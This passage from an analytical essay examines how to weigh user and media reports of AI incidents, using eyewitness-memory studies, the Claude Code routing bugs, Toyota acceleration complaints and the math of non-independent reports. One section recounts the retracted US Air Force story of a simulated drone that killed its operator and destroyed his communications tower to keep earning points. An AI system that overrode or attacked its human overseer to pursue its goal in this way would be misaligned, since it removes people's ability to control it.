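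Users could not have known that there were three bugs, what caused them, or how many other people were affected. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so a person who got a bad server was likely to keep getting it. A programmer could therefore honestly report a terrible week while a colleague noticed nothing unusual, and Anthropic found the mixture of complaints confusing. The company also denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load, a claim outsiders could not check from the answers alone.

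A user in early August could not tell whether a particular bad answer came from a bug. If 5% of answers disappoint people on an ordinary day, the routing error would account for only about one in seven of the bad ones, even if it ruined every answer it touched. Many people who complained early may have been right that something was wrong but mistaken in blaming it for the answer they cited.

Anthropic, too, found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. With millions of users, somebody is always complaining, so one more complaint is almost as likely when nothing is wrong as when something is. The useful evidence is a rise above the usual level of complaints, which the company can measure but a reader of social media mostly cannot.

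The complaints that are easiest to find now are also weaker evidence than they look. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a developer's post, lists "dumber edits, lost context, contradictions" and insists that users had not imagined the problems. But it is dated 9 September, the day after the company's announcement, which could have sharpened the developer's memory of August. The best evidence that people complained in early August is Anthropic's own statement that they did, which it had no obvious reason to invent.

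Even today, such an episode would probably leave no official record, because worse answers that injure nobody fall well short of a "critical safety incident" under the state laws. If Anthropic had not chosen to publish its explanation, the public would have only the complaints.

### Who wants public reports to count

Anthropic promised better tests, but it also said that it needs a continuous signal from users and that reports of specific changes and examples of odd behaviour had helped it find the bugs. This fits the model in which one peculiar detail provides as much evidence as many vague complaints.

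*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, is the fullest policy proposal. It recommends collecting three kinds of report together. Mandatory reports cover incidents that organisations must report by law, usually to a government agency. Voluntary reports, which individuals and groups can submit under clear guidelines, would catch incidents that the mandate does not cover. Citizen reports can come from the public, journalists and watchdog organisations.

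Dixon and Frase's argument is mainly about coverage. They looked at how healthcare, transport and cybersecurity handle incidents and concluded that each kind of reporting is inadequate alone. Healthcare relied on voluntary reports, which missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. They call citizen reporting "invaluable, but insufficient", because nothing guarantees that members of the public will report everything. They also want an independent board to investigate the causes of significant incidents, which would help with the part of the Claude episode that users could not see.

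Dixon and Frase found no significant American legislation on AI incident reporting. California's shared reporting system has since partly filled that gap, but the state is not required to review reports from the public, and it would at least have to count them to benefit from having many witnesses.

Independent reports are hard to count. An editor has to know that two reports describe the same incident before combining them as evidence, and Dixon and Frase complain that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC classify harms so differently that their entries are hard to compare. AIAAIC's editors already consider the volume of reports, along with relevance, impact and credibility, when they decide what to include. But forty articles may all be based on one person's post, so the volume of reports can overstate the number of independent witnesses.

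## The case for judging each report by how it was obtained

Five minutes after a car stops, its driver might write down what it did. Or the driver might describe it to a journalist a month later, after reading other owners' complaints. Both are informal reports by the same person, but the first deserves much more trust. Proponents of the third position therefore judge each report by how it was obtained, instead of ranking reports by who made them or counting them. They consider when the person first gave an account, who asked for it and in what words, and what the person had already heard.

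The case for judging each report by how it was obtained comes from a dispute among psychologists about police witnesses. The same questions apply to companies. An engineer's note from the night of a failure may be better evidence of what the engineer saw than the filing the company sends two weeks later.

### Memory as forensic evidence

This case follows an argument by Wixted, Mickes and Fisher in *Rethinking the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory* (2018). They accept that memory is malleable, as Loftus showed, but think psychologists were wrong to conclude that it is inherently unreliable. DNA samples can also be contaminated, and innocent people have gone to prison because of it, but nobody draws that conclusion about DNA evidence. Instead, laboratories take precautions against contamination, and courts ask whether they did.

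A DNA result also comes with a measure of how conclusive it is. A damaged sample might match one person in four, while a complete one might match one in many trillions. If courts convicted people on one-in-four matches, the courts would be at fault, not the test. Wixted and colleagues treat a witness's confidence the first time anyone tests their memory as the equivalent measure. In this sense, a witness can make mistakes and still be reliable, as long as they are unsure when they are likely to be wrong.

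They expect an account to be very reliable under five conditions:

- the witness has not met distorting information;
- nobody has tested the witness's memory of the event before;
- the questions do not lead the witness towards an answer;
- the witness leaves out doubtful details or says that they are doubtful;
- the investigator gives those details less weight.

Some of the evidence that Wixted and colleagues collected concerns picking a suspect from a police lineup. Across 15 laboratory studies, accuracy rose steeply with confidence, and a study of real robbery cases in Houston found a similar pattern, although most of those robberies involved a weapon. The evidence on recall matters more for incident reports. The table gives the main results they collected.

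| What the witnesses described | Share of details that were correct |
|---|---|
| A meeting they had attended 3 to 43 days earlier | 87–88% |
| Eight real assaults, checked against security cameras | 96% |
| Armed robbers in Oslo, checked against security cameras | 87% |
| A supermarket robbery, three months later | 61% at low confidence, 85% at the highest |
| A filmed crime, in their own words | 90% of plain statements, 65% of hedged ones |
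| A filmed crime, with or without the option to say "I don't know" | 91% with it, 79% without |

These percentages cover only details that witnesses mentioned and researchers could check, so a witness could score 96% and still leave out most of what happened. The supermarket figures come from nine people, who gave low ratings to only 44 of 573 details.

The result for hedged statements is probably the most useful to readers of incident reports, because they can apply it without a special interview. Witnesses were wrong 35% of the time when they said "I think" or "maybe", compared with 10% when they made a plain statement. A journalist who changes "I think it braked by itself" to "the car braked by itself" removes a good clue to how far to believe the driver.

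### Why the first account matters most

Loftus also co-wrote *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once* (2021) with Wixted, Gary Wells and Brandon Garrett. This paper takes the argument furthest, and its central claim is that "testing memory contaminates memory".

The Association for Psychological Science's *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once*, a summary of the paper, explains how this happens. A witness who looks at a lineup compares each face with their memory of the criminal and forms a new memory of every face. At a second lineup or in court, the suspect looks familiar, and the witness may think they remember him from the crime when they remember him from the first lineup. This can happen even if the police ran both lineups perfectly and the suspect is innocent. The witness against Charles Don Flores, whom a Texas court sentenced to death for murder, did not pick him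 out of the first lineup but confidently identified him at trial.

The best-known real-world evidence is Garrett's study of 161 people whom witnesses had misidentified and DNA later cleared. All the witnesses were confident at trial. According to Wixted and colleagues, the trial records show the witness's initial confidence in 57% of the cases, and in all of those the witness had been uncertain at best. The Association for Psychological Science describes the 57% differently, as the cases in which witnesses recalled some problem with their first identification, such as low confidence or choosing somebody else. If that description is right, the 57% includes only cases with a problem by definition, and the other 43% could include witnesses who were sure and wrong from the start. Much of this evidence also depends on what witnesses remembered at trial about their earlier doubts.

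A lineup tests whether a witness recognises a face by showing them the suspect, so the test itself adds information. Asking a witness to describe an event with an open question such as "What happened?" adds almost nothing, and several experiments on witness interviews have found that asking one early can even help. Leading questions such as "What was the shadow like?" are more like lineups because they supply the answer they are supposed to test.

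Repeating an account can still make a witness overconfident. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2022), in *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort*, showed people a staged crime and interviewed them immediately and again two weeks later. Half of them also did a repetition task in between. Confidence, hesitation and hedging all helped to predict which details were right, even after two weeks, but repetition made people more confident in details they had wrong. A user who has already described an AI incident to friends, a lawyer and several journalists may therefore sound surer than they did at first without having learned anything new.

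The first account of an AI incident is often informal, such as a message to a friend or a complaint to customer support. If reports are judged by how they were obtained, this account is better evidence of what the user noticed than a later newspaper interview, though readers who trust polished sources will tend to prefer the interview. The interview may still add documents or an expert's opinion that the user did not have.

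### How often conditions are clean

Wade, Nash and Lindsay agree with much of the 2018 article in their reply, *Reasons to Doubt the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory*, including that people have understated how reliable witnesses can be. But they object that memory can be reliable under clean conditions and still be unreliable in practice if those conditions are rare, though nobody knows how rare they are.

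In the 2018 article, descriptions of the Oslo robbers were 87% correct, but descriptions of the man who murdered Anna Lindh, Sweden's foreign minister, were only 58% correct, probably because the witnesses had talked together before the police interviewed them. If nine accounts in ten are as accurate as those from Oslo and the rest are like those from the Lindh case, average accuracy is 84%. If only one in ten is that accurate, the average is 61%. Someone who cannot tell the two kinds of account apart has to use the average for both, without knowing what it is.

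Wade and colleagues give reasons for pessimism. In a survey of more than 600 American police agencies, fewer than a third followed some recommended practices, including asking witnesses how confident they were in their identification. Witnesses often discuss a crime with each other before an official interview, and victims may first talk to doctors, friends or family. Expectations and wishes can also change a memory without the witness noticing, so asking witnesses whether anything has influenced them will not reliably detect contamination.

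They also doubt that the clean cases should be called "reliable". By their reading of the supermarket study, about 10% of the details witnesses were absolutely certain of were wrong. Based on the averages in the 2018 article, the figure is 15%. Either error rate is low enough for deciding which incidents to investigate, but too high for treating one confident user's description as settled.

Wixted and colleagues answered part of this by arguing that if contamination usually ruined memories before the first police lineup, the DNA cases should include many witnesses who were confident and wrong at the start, but Garrett found none. The ambiguity about the 57% weakens that argument. The argument also concerns memory for faces, so it offers little help with a user's account of a chatbot.

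Conditions are probably worse for AI incidents than for crimes. Someone whose chatbot behaves strangely can search for other people's complaints within seconds, and has an obvious reason to do so before reporting it. Wade and colleagues therefore seem right that a report with no information about how it was obtained should not get the benefit of the doubt. But this is no reason to return to ranking reports by source, because an official filing may also omit whom the company interviewed and when.

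### Recent evidence against confidence

*Do witnesses of functional/dissociative seizures recall them accurately?* (Noble, Lane and colleagues, July 2026) is directly relevant to people who report something weeks after seeing it. In the study, 300 British adults watched a home video, nearly seven minutes long, of a woman having a seizure of a kind that people can mistake for epilepsy. Half the participants answered 15 questions about the video after a nine-minute distraction, and everyone was due to answer them two or seven weeks later. Five neurologists had agreed on the right answers.

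| When people answered | Average score | Knew that her eyes were closed |
|---|---|---|
| Same session | 67.0% | 85% |
| Two weeks later | 58.8% | 58% |
| Seven weeks later | 53.4% | 41% |

These people got a third of the answers wrong at the first attempt, even though they had a long, clear view and nobody had misled them. Their accuracy looks much lower than the 85% to 96% that Wixted and colleagues report, but the tasks differed. In most of the studies by Wixted and colleagues, witnesses could choose what to mention, while Noble and colleagues chose the questions, including some about details that even the neurologists disputed.

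Witnesses' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was 0.16 at two weeks and 0.33 at seven weeks. Noble and colleagues conclude that doctors should not treat a witness's confidence as a sign of reliability.

The experiment does not quite test the 2018 claim, because people rated their confidence only at the follow-up, long after the clean first test. They also gave one rating for all 15 answers, so the study can show whether confident people were more accurate than hesitant ones, but not whether people were more accurate on the details they felt sure of. Wixted and colleagues also argue that correlations can hide a strong relationship between confidence and accuracy.

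An incident database could end its form with the question "How sure are you?", but the answers would be nearly worthless for a report made weeks later. Hedges attached to particular details look more promising. An editor also should not dismiss a late report because its author sounds hesitant. *The effects of delay on objective memory and on the subjective experience* (2025) summarises an experiment by Spearing and Wade, which found that people were slightly overconfident immediately after watching a filmed crime but underconfident a week or a month later.

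The other recent challenge concerns recognizing faces, so it matters mainly for wrongful arrests. In *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025) had 1,055 people, 842 of them children, watch a theft through a virtual-reality headset. The two thieves were visible for either 6 or 34 seconds. Participants then viewed a separate lineup for each thief, but only one of the two lineups included the thief. When children picked a suspect and said they were very sure, they were right only about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean the suspect was as likely to be innocent as guilty.

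Adults were very sure in 15 of their 426 decisions, too few for Moore and colleagues to plot accuracy at that level of confidence. Nine of the 15 were wrong. But the adults' memories were poor and they rarely said they were very sure, which is roughly how Wixted and colleagues say witnesses should behave.

Moore and colleagues take the claim about highly confident witnesses to mean that they are at least 95% accurate. They list earlier studies in which adults fell short of that under fairly ordinary conditions, such as a delay of ten minutes or being over 30. The broader link between confidence and accuracy has held up better. Carlson, Lockamyeir and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship*, still describe identifications made with immediate high confidence as more accurate.

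### Asking early

If early accounts are better, a database could try to collect them instead of waiting for journalists. In *Look into my eyes* (2023), an experiment on interviews by human and computer-generated interviewers, people questioned one day after an event gave an average of 67.5 correct details, compared with 37.1 for people questioned after six weeks. The number of wrong details hardly differed, at 4.8 and 6.0, so delay mostly reduced how much correct information people gave. About 93% of the early group's details were correct, compared with about 86% of the late group's.

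A short early account can also protect a later, longer one. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) divided 90 adults into three groups. Ten minutes after witnessing an event, one group answered brief questions from a person, another answered similar questions from a chatbot, and the third gave no account. A week later, a human interviewer questioned all of them in depth.

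| First account | Correct details a week later | Accuracy a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 56.7 | 88.9% |
| Person | 52.5 | 89.9% |
| None | 38.2 | 85.2% |

The chatbot and the person did about equally well, within the study's margin of error. Even the chatbot group recalled only about half of the 111 details the researchers were looking for, so a detail's absence from a report is not evidence that it did not happen.

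A database could accept two or three sentences on the day of an incident and ask for the rest later, because demanding a complete report at once may lead people to put it off. An automated interviewer could take the short account at any hour. A chatbot that improvises might suggest details of its own, however, and the experiment with ChatCharlie doesn't rule this out because ChatCharlie asked a planned series of questions.

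### Asking openly

The best-studied way of questioning witnesses is the cognitive interview, in which the interviewer asks the witness to mentally return to the scene and report everything, however trivial. Koehnken, Milne and colleagues' *The cognitive interview* (1999), which pooled 42 studies of nearly 2,500 people, found a large increase in correct details (0.87 standard deviations) and a smaller increase in wrong details (0.28) compared with ordinary interviews. Accuracy was about the same, at 85% for cognitive interviews and 82% for ordinary ones.

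A database has no interviewers, but psychologists have adapted parts of this method into a booklet that witnesses complete on their own, called the Self-Administered Interview. Witnesses first follow instructions to think themselves back into the scene and write a full account in their own words, without guessing. They then answer questions about the people involved, draw a sketch and respond to prompts for details they may have left out, such as the weather.

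*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Self-Administered Interview©* (Horry, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) combined 19 studies. People using the interview booklet initially gave more correct details than people using other formats, but they also gave more wrong ones, and their accuracy was slightly lower. When questioned later, people who had completed the booklet gave fuller and more accurate accounts than people who had not. Two of the review team helped to invent the booklet, though they give it to researchers and police free of charge.

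The later benefit may be less dependable than the review suggests. In two experiments with 114 and 141 people, Bird, Wiener and Attard-Johnson found that the booklet improved immediate recall but did not produce more correct information after a delay (*The efficacy of the Self-Administered Interview in minimising the misinformation effect*, 2024). The evidence for set questions is also mixed. In an earlier study, Noble and colleagues found that answering them straight after watching an epileptic seizure improved later scores by about 7%. In the 2026 experiment, people who began with set questions later scored 54.7%, against 57.6% for people who had first described the seizure freely, a difference that could be due to chance.

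The study closest to a test of an AI incident form is *The Self-Administered Witness Interview Tool (SAW-IT)*, in which MacLean, Gabbert and Hope (2019) adapted the booklet for workplace accidents and compared it with a one-page report modeled on a construction company's. They analysed accounts by 104 students who had watched a 78-second film of a forklift hitting a pedestrian at a blind corner.

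| Average per report | SAW-IT | One-page form |
|---|---|---|
| Correct details | 20.0 | 14.3 |
| Accuracy, leaving out opinions | 85% | 85% |
| Opinions, such as "driving too fast" | 10.9 | 4.0 |

The longer form collected 40% more correct facts but also nearly three times as many opinions. Its checklist of possible factors, from equipment to working conditions, may have prompted some of those opinions, since students who had seen one short film were unlikely to know much about the company's procedures. An AI incident form that opens with a list of failures such as "bias" or "loss of control" could have the same effect. It would be safer to begin with "What happened?" and an empty box, allow "I don't know" as an answer to every later question, and provide a separate box for opinions about the cause.

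### Keeping the first version and asking what came before it

A form should also save the first account with the time of writing and never overwrite it. If the reporter later remembers something or corrects a mistake, the database can store that as a second dated entry. Editors who tidy the language should keep the original, because editing can easily remove a hedge. Regulators could do the same with company filings. If a developer amended its report, they could compare the two versions to see what changed after the lawyers and engineers had conferred.

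MacLean and colleagues also tested whether what witnesses read between the event and the report affects what they report. After the film, some students read that the forklift driver had a clean safety record, and others read that he had caused accidents before. On average, the first group assigned him 27% of the blame and the second group 47%. The groups did not differ significantly in how many correct or incorrect details they gave. The researchers had excluded 49 of the original 153 students for misjudging the record they had read. They found the same significant effects when they included everyone and grouped them by how safe they thought the driver was.

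Background reading may distort a user's explanation more than their description. A driver who has read about faulty braking software could still report accurately that the car stopped suddenly, but might be wrong about why. After users describe the incident in their own words, the form could ask, "Before you wrote this, what had you read or heard about similar problems, and where?" People can't always tell what influenced them, as Wade and colleagues warn, but they can often name an article or a thread, and an editor can check whether a suspicious detail appears there.

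Most people who submit to the AI Incident Database could not answer these questions, because they are passing on somebody else's article. The form could ask for a link to the earliest post or complaint behind the article, and the database could save a copy before anyone edits or deletes the original.

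## Are separate reports really independent?

In the earlier example, five informal reports raised the probability of an incident from 1% to 71%. The calculation assumed the reports were independent, meaning their errors had no common cause. Much of the disagreement between people who count reports and people who distrust them is about how often that assumption holds.

Separate reports may not be independent, because witnesses can pick up each other's mistakes before they report, or journalists can repeat a story without checking it. People who have never been in contact can also make the same mistake for the same reason, which is harder to spot.

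### Witnesses who talk first

Memory conformity occurs when one witness's account influences another's, making the two more alike. In the best-known experiment on it, Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003), in *Memory conformity*, showed pairs of people a filmed crime. Each person saw it from a different angle, with two details that their partner could not see, but both thought they had watched the same film. Only some of the pairs discussed the crime before everyone recalled it alone.

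Of the people who had talked, 71% reported at least one detail that only their partner had seen. Adults over 60 were no more susceptible than those under 31. This could happen without anyone lying or being wrong about the crime, but a police officer comparing the two accounts would have counted two witnesses to a detail that only one had seen.

Witnesses often talk to each other about what they saw. *Memory Conformity Between Eyewitnesses* (Gabbert, Wright and colleagues, 2012) cites an Australian survey in which 86% of students who had seen a crime with other witnesses present said they had discussed it with another witness.

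In *When Eyewitnesses Talk*, Wright, Memon and colleagues explain why people adopt each other's details. Some do it to avoid an argument, and others because they trust the other person's memory more than their own, especially if that person sounds confident. People can also come to remember seeing what they only heard from someone else. In one experiment, participants tried to mark the details they remembered only from their partner. They marked about half of the details they had wrongly borrowed and believed they had seen the rest themselves.

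The effect also occurs over the internet. Kękuś, Szpitalak and colleagues (2024), in *Online misinformation can distort witnesses’ memories*, had 36 pairs watch a short film at home about an electrician who steals from a house. The partners' versions differed in eight details, such as the colour of the thief's cap. Each pair discussed four of those details on a video call, and then each person took a test alone. They were right 74% of the time on details they had not discussed, but only 38% of the time on details their partner had misinformed them about.

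When people disputed their partner's version of a detail, they later got the detail right 84% of the time, compared with 17% when they didn't dispute it. The people who objected probably remembered the detail better in the first place, so this doesn't prove that arguing protects memory.

Reading a stranger's complaint should have a weaker effect than a conversation. In another experiment that Gabbert, Wright and colleagues describe, people more often adopted false details from someone they talked to than from a written account. But a popular post can reach millions of people, far more than a conversation does.

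One of the clearest real cases followed the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. Three employees were present when Timothy McVeigh rented the truck he used. One of them confidently remembered a second man, and the other two described him only after the three had talked. The FBI spent a lot of effort looking for an accomplice it now thinks never existed. All three reports probably came from the confident employee's mistaken memory of a different customer.

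Something similar seems to have happened after the murder of Anna Lindh, when witnesses gave the unusually poor descriptions mentioned earlier. Police kept the witnesses together in a small room before interviewing them. One witness mentioned a camouflage military jacket, and several then described it to officers, who put it in a national alert. Security cameras showed that the killer had worn a grey hooded sweatshirt.

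In *'I saw the man who killed Anna Lindh!'* (2013), Granhag and colleagues compared the statements of 29 witnesses with the camera footage. They say only that the witnesses' influence on each other may have caused errors in the statements, and some of those errors would surely have occurred anyway. They also found that descriptions of the killer's clothes became more accurate after the media published pictures of him. Outside information can therefore improve an account, but the improved account doesn't independently confirm the pictures.

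Investigators knew about the jacket because they had the footage and the witnesses admitted talking. Hope and Gabbert point out in *Memory at the Sharp End* that without such evidence, it is hard to tell from the statements where an error came from.

### Discussion can also remove errors

Vredeveldt and van Koppen (2018), in *Recounting a Common Experience*, think psychologists have given an incomplete account. They showed a 70-second film to 75 pairs of strangers and interviewed everyone three times. The first and third interviews were individual, but in the second, some pairs answered together and others separately.

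Over the first two interviews, pairs who had answered together made about 12 different errors, compared with 14.7 for pairs who had always answered separately. In the joint interviews, people seem to have dropped mistakes that their partner did not support. The benefit was modest, and after the third interview the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

The two lines of research conflict less than they appear to. Gabbert, Memon and Allan gave partners different films, so anyone who adopted a partner's detail reported something they had not seen. In Vredeveldt and van Koppen's study, both partners watched the same film, so a detail from one could be something the other had also seen. Real witnesses are more like the second group because they saw the same event, although they can also talk for days with no interviewer present.

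Discussion between witnesses can make their accounts more accurate, but it also makes them less independent. Two witnesses who agree after talking may deserve more trust than either would alone, but they deserve less than two who agree without having talked. Vredeveldt and van Koppen recommend interviewing witnesses separately first and then together. A website that collects incident reports could do something similar by taking a user's account before showing similar complaints.

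This also applies to accountable records. Hope and Gabbert mention Robert Dziekanski, who died in Vancouver in 2007 after police used a Taser on him. An inquiry found that the officers' discussions had led them to give "surprisingly similar accounts". Likewise, a filing that five engineers write together and all sign should count as one account.

### What one shared source does to five reports

In the five-report example, each user reports an incident with probability 0.6 if it happened and 0.2 if it did not. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all five reports come from one source, perhaps because five people are repeating the same post. In that case they are worth only as much as one report. The combined likelihood ratio becomes:

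(0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6⁵) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵) ≈ 6.4

The top line is the probability of getting all five reports if the incident happened, and the bottom line is the probability if it did not. The ratio falls from 243 to 6.4, which lowers the probability that the incident happened from 71% to 6%.

A 10% chance of a shared source weakens the evidence so much because five independent reports are very unlikely to all be false, with a probability of about 3 in 10,000. One false post repeated by five people is far more likely, with a probability of 2 in 100 here. If the five reports are false, they almost certainly share a source. Even a 1% chance of a shared source cuts the ratio to 36 and the probability to about one in four.

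The table extends the example to other numbers of reports, again assuming that everyone who could have reported did so.

| Reports | Ratio if certainly independent | Ratio with a 10% chance of one source | Probability of the incident with that 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 | 6.9 | 6% |
| 3 | 27 | 9.4 | 9% |
| 5 | 243 | 6.4 | 6% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 3.3 | 3% |

In this example, each matching report after the third makes the incident less likely. Users report a real incident only 60% of the time, so all ten users would rarely report one independently, and a shared post is a better explanation when all ten do.

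Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in a model of police lineups. They supposed that one lineup in 10,000 is so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. Ten unanimous witnesses are then slightly weaker evidence than three, though the suspect is still about 98% likely to be guilty. But if one lineup in a hundred is biased this way, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt up to 95%. Gunn and colleagues argue that the ancient Jewish rule of acquitting a defendant whom every judge had voted to condemn made statistical sense.

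The fall in the ratio depends on knowing that nobody stayed silent, and an incident database almost never provides that information. It also depends on some real incidents going unreported. If users reported every real incident, the ratio in the example would climb towards 50 and stay there. So the limit on what extra reports can add is a more dependable result than the fall.

Finding out where reports came from can help more than collecting more of them. If an editor establishes that three reports came from users who had no contact with each other and had not read the same posts, the probability in this example is 21%. Without that tracing, the probability stays at or below 9%, however many reports there are.

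A shared source also weakens the argument about peculiar details, such as the Thai words in a chatbot's English answers. Matching details make coincidence unlikely, but they don't make copying any less likely, because people who copy a story copy its peculiar details too, as with the camouflage jacket.

### The missing denominator

Even independent reports can mislead a reader who does not know how many people could have made them. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of mistakenly reporting a certain fault in a given month. Even if the fault does not exist, about ten reports will arrive in an average month, and at least five will arrive in 97 months out of 100.

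Someone who finds five of these reports online and multiplies their likelihood ratios will be badly wrong, because the calculation leaves out the nearly one million other users who reported nothing.

How strongly a number of reports suggests a fault depends on how many would be expected if nothing were wrong. Suppose a real fault would double the expected number from ten to twenty. Ten reports would then be evidence against the fault, by a factor of about 21. Fifteen would be slight evidence for it, by a factor of 1.5, and twenty would be strong evidence, by a factor of 48. The expected number also depends on how many people use the product, so ten reports might be alarming for a product with a thousand users but reassuring for one with a million.

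Car regulators can compare complaint rates between models because they know roughly how many cars of each model are on the road. *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011), a report by the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes a petition from the owner of a 1999 Lexus that had allegedly accelerated by itself. The owner cited other drivers' complaints as proof of a defect. NHTSA compared the model's complaint rate with those of two similar cars, found nothing unusual and denied the petition.

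Outsiders seldom know how many people used a particular version of a chatbot last month. Incident databases add a further difficulty because their numbers also depend on what journalists find interesting. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (2024), three students, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, describe how coverage of robot accidents in the AI Incident Database fell after 2018 while coverage of self-driving cars grew. Reports about generative AI surged in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The students warn that the database can't be used to work out the total number of incidents.

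### One speech, many articles

Russo, Orlando and colleagues (*Automating AI Failure Tracking*, 2025) used 3,805 reports from the AI Incident Database about 815 incidents, or nearly five per incident. To illustrate how reports relate to incidents, they describe an accident at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, where a machine punctured a can of bear repellent. They call two articles about it "independent accounts", but the second attributes its description of the accident to "local news reports". That article adds a statement from Amazon but is not a second independent source for what the machine did.

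Russo and colleagues built software that compares the text of a new report with existing incidents and suggests where it belongs. Editors could use a similar comparison to look for copied passages. They would still have to check any matches by hand, because two people who saw the same accident will use some of the same words.

Copying had more serious results in 2023. That May, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's write-up, Hamilton described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites. When the human operator told it not to attack, the drone killed the operator. After being trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

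The Irish Times (2023) reported this as a test on 2 June, quoting the colonel at length. Jalopnik later acknowledged, in *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*, that it and other outlets had picked up the story when the society published its write-up.

There had been no test. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that the society added a correction on 2 June, in which Hamilton admitted he had misspoken and called the story a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Three days later, Tuquero (2023) was still correcting an Instagram video that presented the test as real, in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*.

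A reader who counted each article as a separate report would have become almost certain that the test took place. But all the articles relied on one speech by Hamilton, who had not witnessed the test, which never happened. Choosing a more authoritative source would not have helped, since Hamilton was in charge of AI testing and the newspapers quoted the society's write-up correctly.

The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* handled the story more carefully. It asked the Air Force for details and listed what nobody had explained, such as why the drone could attack without permission. It also noted that press officers at headquarters might not know about an obscure simulation at one base, so their denial alone was not conclusive. Hamilton's retraction carries more weight because Hamilton was the story's only source, though some pressure to withdraw an embarrassing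 story may have played a part.

A quick correction may not fix the entry in a database that follows the majority of articles, as the OECD's monitor does. If twenty outlets repeat a false story and five correct it, the database will record the false version.

### Toyota complaints and publicity

Publicity can also increase the number of original complaints, as it did with unintended acceleration, the regulator's term for any acceleration the driver did not intend. In the 2000s, many Toyota owners said their cars had sped up by themselves. Some blamed the electronic throttle, which had replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the engine.

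NHTSA searched about 427,000 complaints from January 2000 to early March 2010, covering all makes of car, and found roughly 3,000 about unintended acceleration in Toyotas. It calculated that 71% of such complaints arrived after Toyota announced a major recall in October 2009, and that 43% arrived in February and March 2010, around the time of congressional hearings.

The cars had probably not become more dangerous that winter. Over the previous decade, people had filed 64% of their complaints within a month of the incident. In early 2010, 42% of complaints about unintended acceleration were filed that quickly, and 26% concerned incidents more than a year old. Complaints about other faults and other manufacturers' cars rose too. In the almost ten years before the recall, NHTSA had received 11 complaints about deaths possibly linked to unintended acceleration in Toyotas. It received 39 more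 in the next five months, half of them about incidents more than two years old.

A late complaint can still be true, and many of these owners may have learned from the news that they could complain to NHTSA. But the number of complaints no longer showed how many incidents had occurred, and the owners could have read months of coverage before describing their own incidents.

Earlier complaints also led to later ones. Between 2005 and 2009, NHTSA received four petitions to investigate the electronic throttle, and each cited the large number of complaints. NHTSA says media reports about each petition led to more complaints.

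To settle the question, NHTSA enlisted NASA engineers, who found no electronic cause of the large throttle openings that drivers described. NHTSA did find two mechanical defects: floor mats could trap the accelerator, and some pedals stuck. Toyota recalled more than seven million vehicles because of these defects.

Neither defect explained the most common kind of complaint, in which a car surged forward during parking even though the driver was sure they had pressed the brake. NHTSA concluded that these drivers had very likely pressed the accelerator by mistake. In its tests, the brakes could hold a car even at full throttle. It also inspected vehicles from alleged incidents in 2010, and their data recorders showed that drivers had generally not braked, or had braked only in the last second or so.

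These drivers did not need to talk to each other or read the news to make the same mistake. Each could honestly report that the brakes had failed, and they would have told the same story if interviewed separately. An editor who found no sign of copying would have wrongly concluded that their reports were independent.

Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy, disputed the findings, arguing that NASA had found several ways for the electronics to cause unintended acceleration. One involved tin whiskers, hair-like growths of metal that can short-circuit a pedal sensor. NHTSA agreed that a whisker had damaged one pedal it examined, but said the resulting jerky acceleration stopped when the driver released the pedal. NASA also accepted that two faults could in theory combine to cause unintended acceleration, though it found no evidence that this had happened on the road. The inquiry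 therefore made an electronic cause of the dramatic incidents unlikely without ruling it out. NASA's agreement is more valuable than NHTSA's own conclusion, because NHTSA had already turned down several petitions on the same question.

Consumer Reports' *Special report* (2011) describes a drop in complaints in the year after the February 2010 peak. The repairs may have worked, or the story may have left the news. The number of complaints cannot show which, for the same reason the earlier rise could not show that the cars had got worse.

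Toyota's own reports to the regulator were not a dependable alternative. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the company paid nearly $33 million in penalties after investigations into whether it had told NHTSA about the defects in time.

A few complaints turned out to be very good evidence. In March 2007 NHTSA opened an investigation after just five complaints about a Lexus model on sale for only a few months. Many of the complaints in that investigation described a problem the agency had not seen in earlier complaints, in which drivers pressed the accelerator on purpose and the car stayed at full power after they lifted their foot. The drivers are unlikely to have borrowed this from earlier coverage, which was mostly about cars surging in parking lots. Investigators found that the drivers had apparently been using the same kind of loose rubber floor mat, and Toyota recalled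 the mats that year.

In August 2009, a floor mat of the wrong size trapped the accelerator of a dealer's loaner Lexus near San Diego, and four people died in the crash. Another customer had driven the same car three days earlier and complained that the mat had trapped the pedal at high speed. Because that one complaint described the cause, it was better evidence of the car's problem than the number of complaints that followed the recall.

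## Do transcripts and logs escape the weaknesses of memory?

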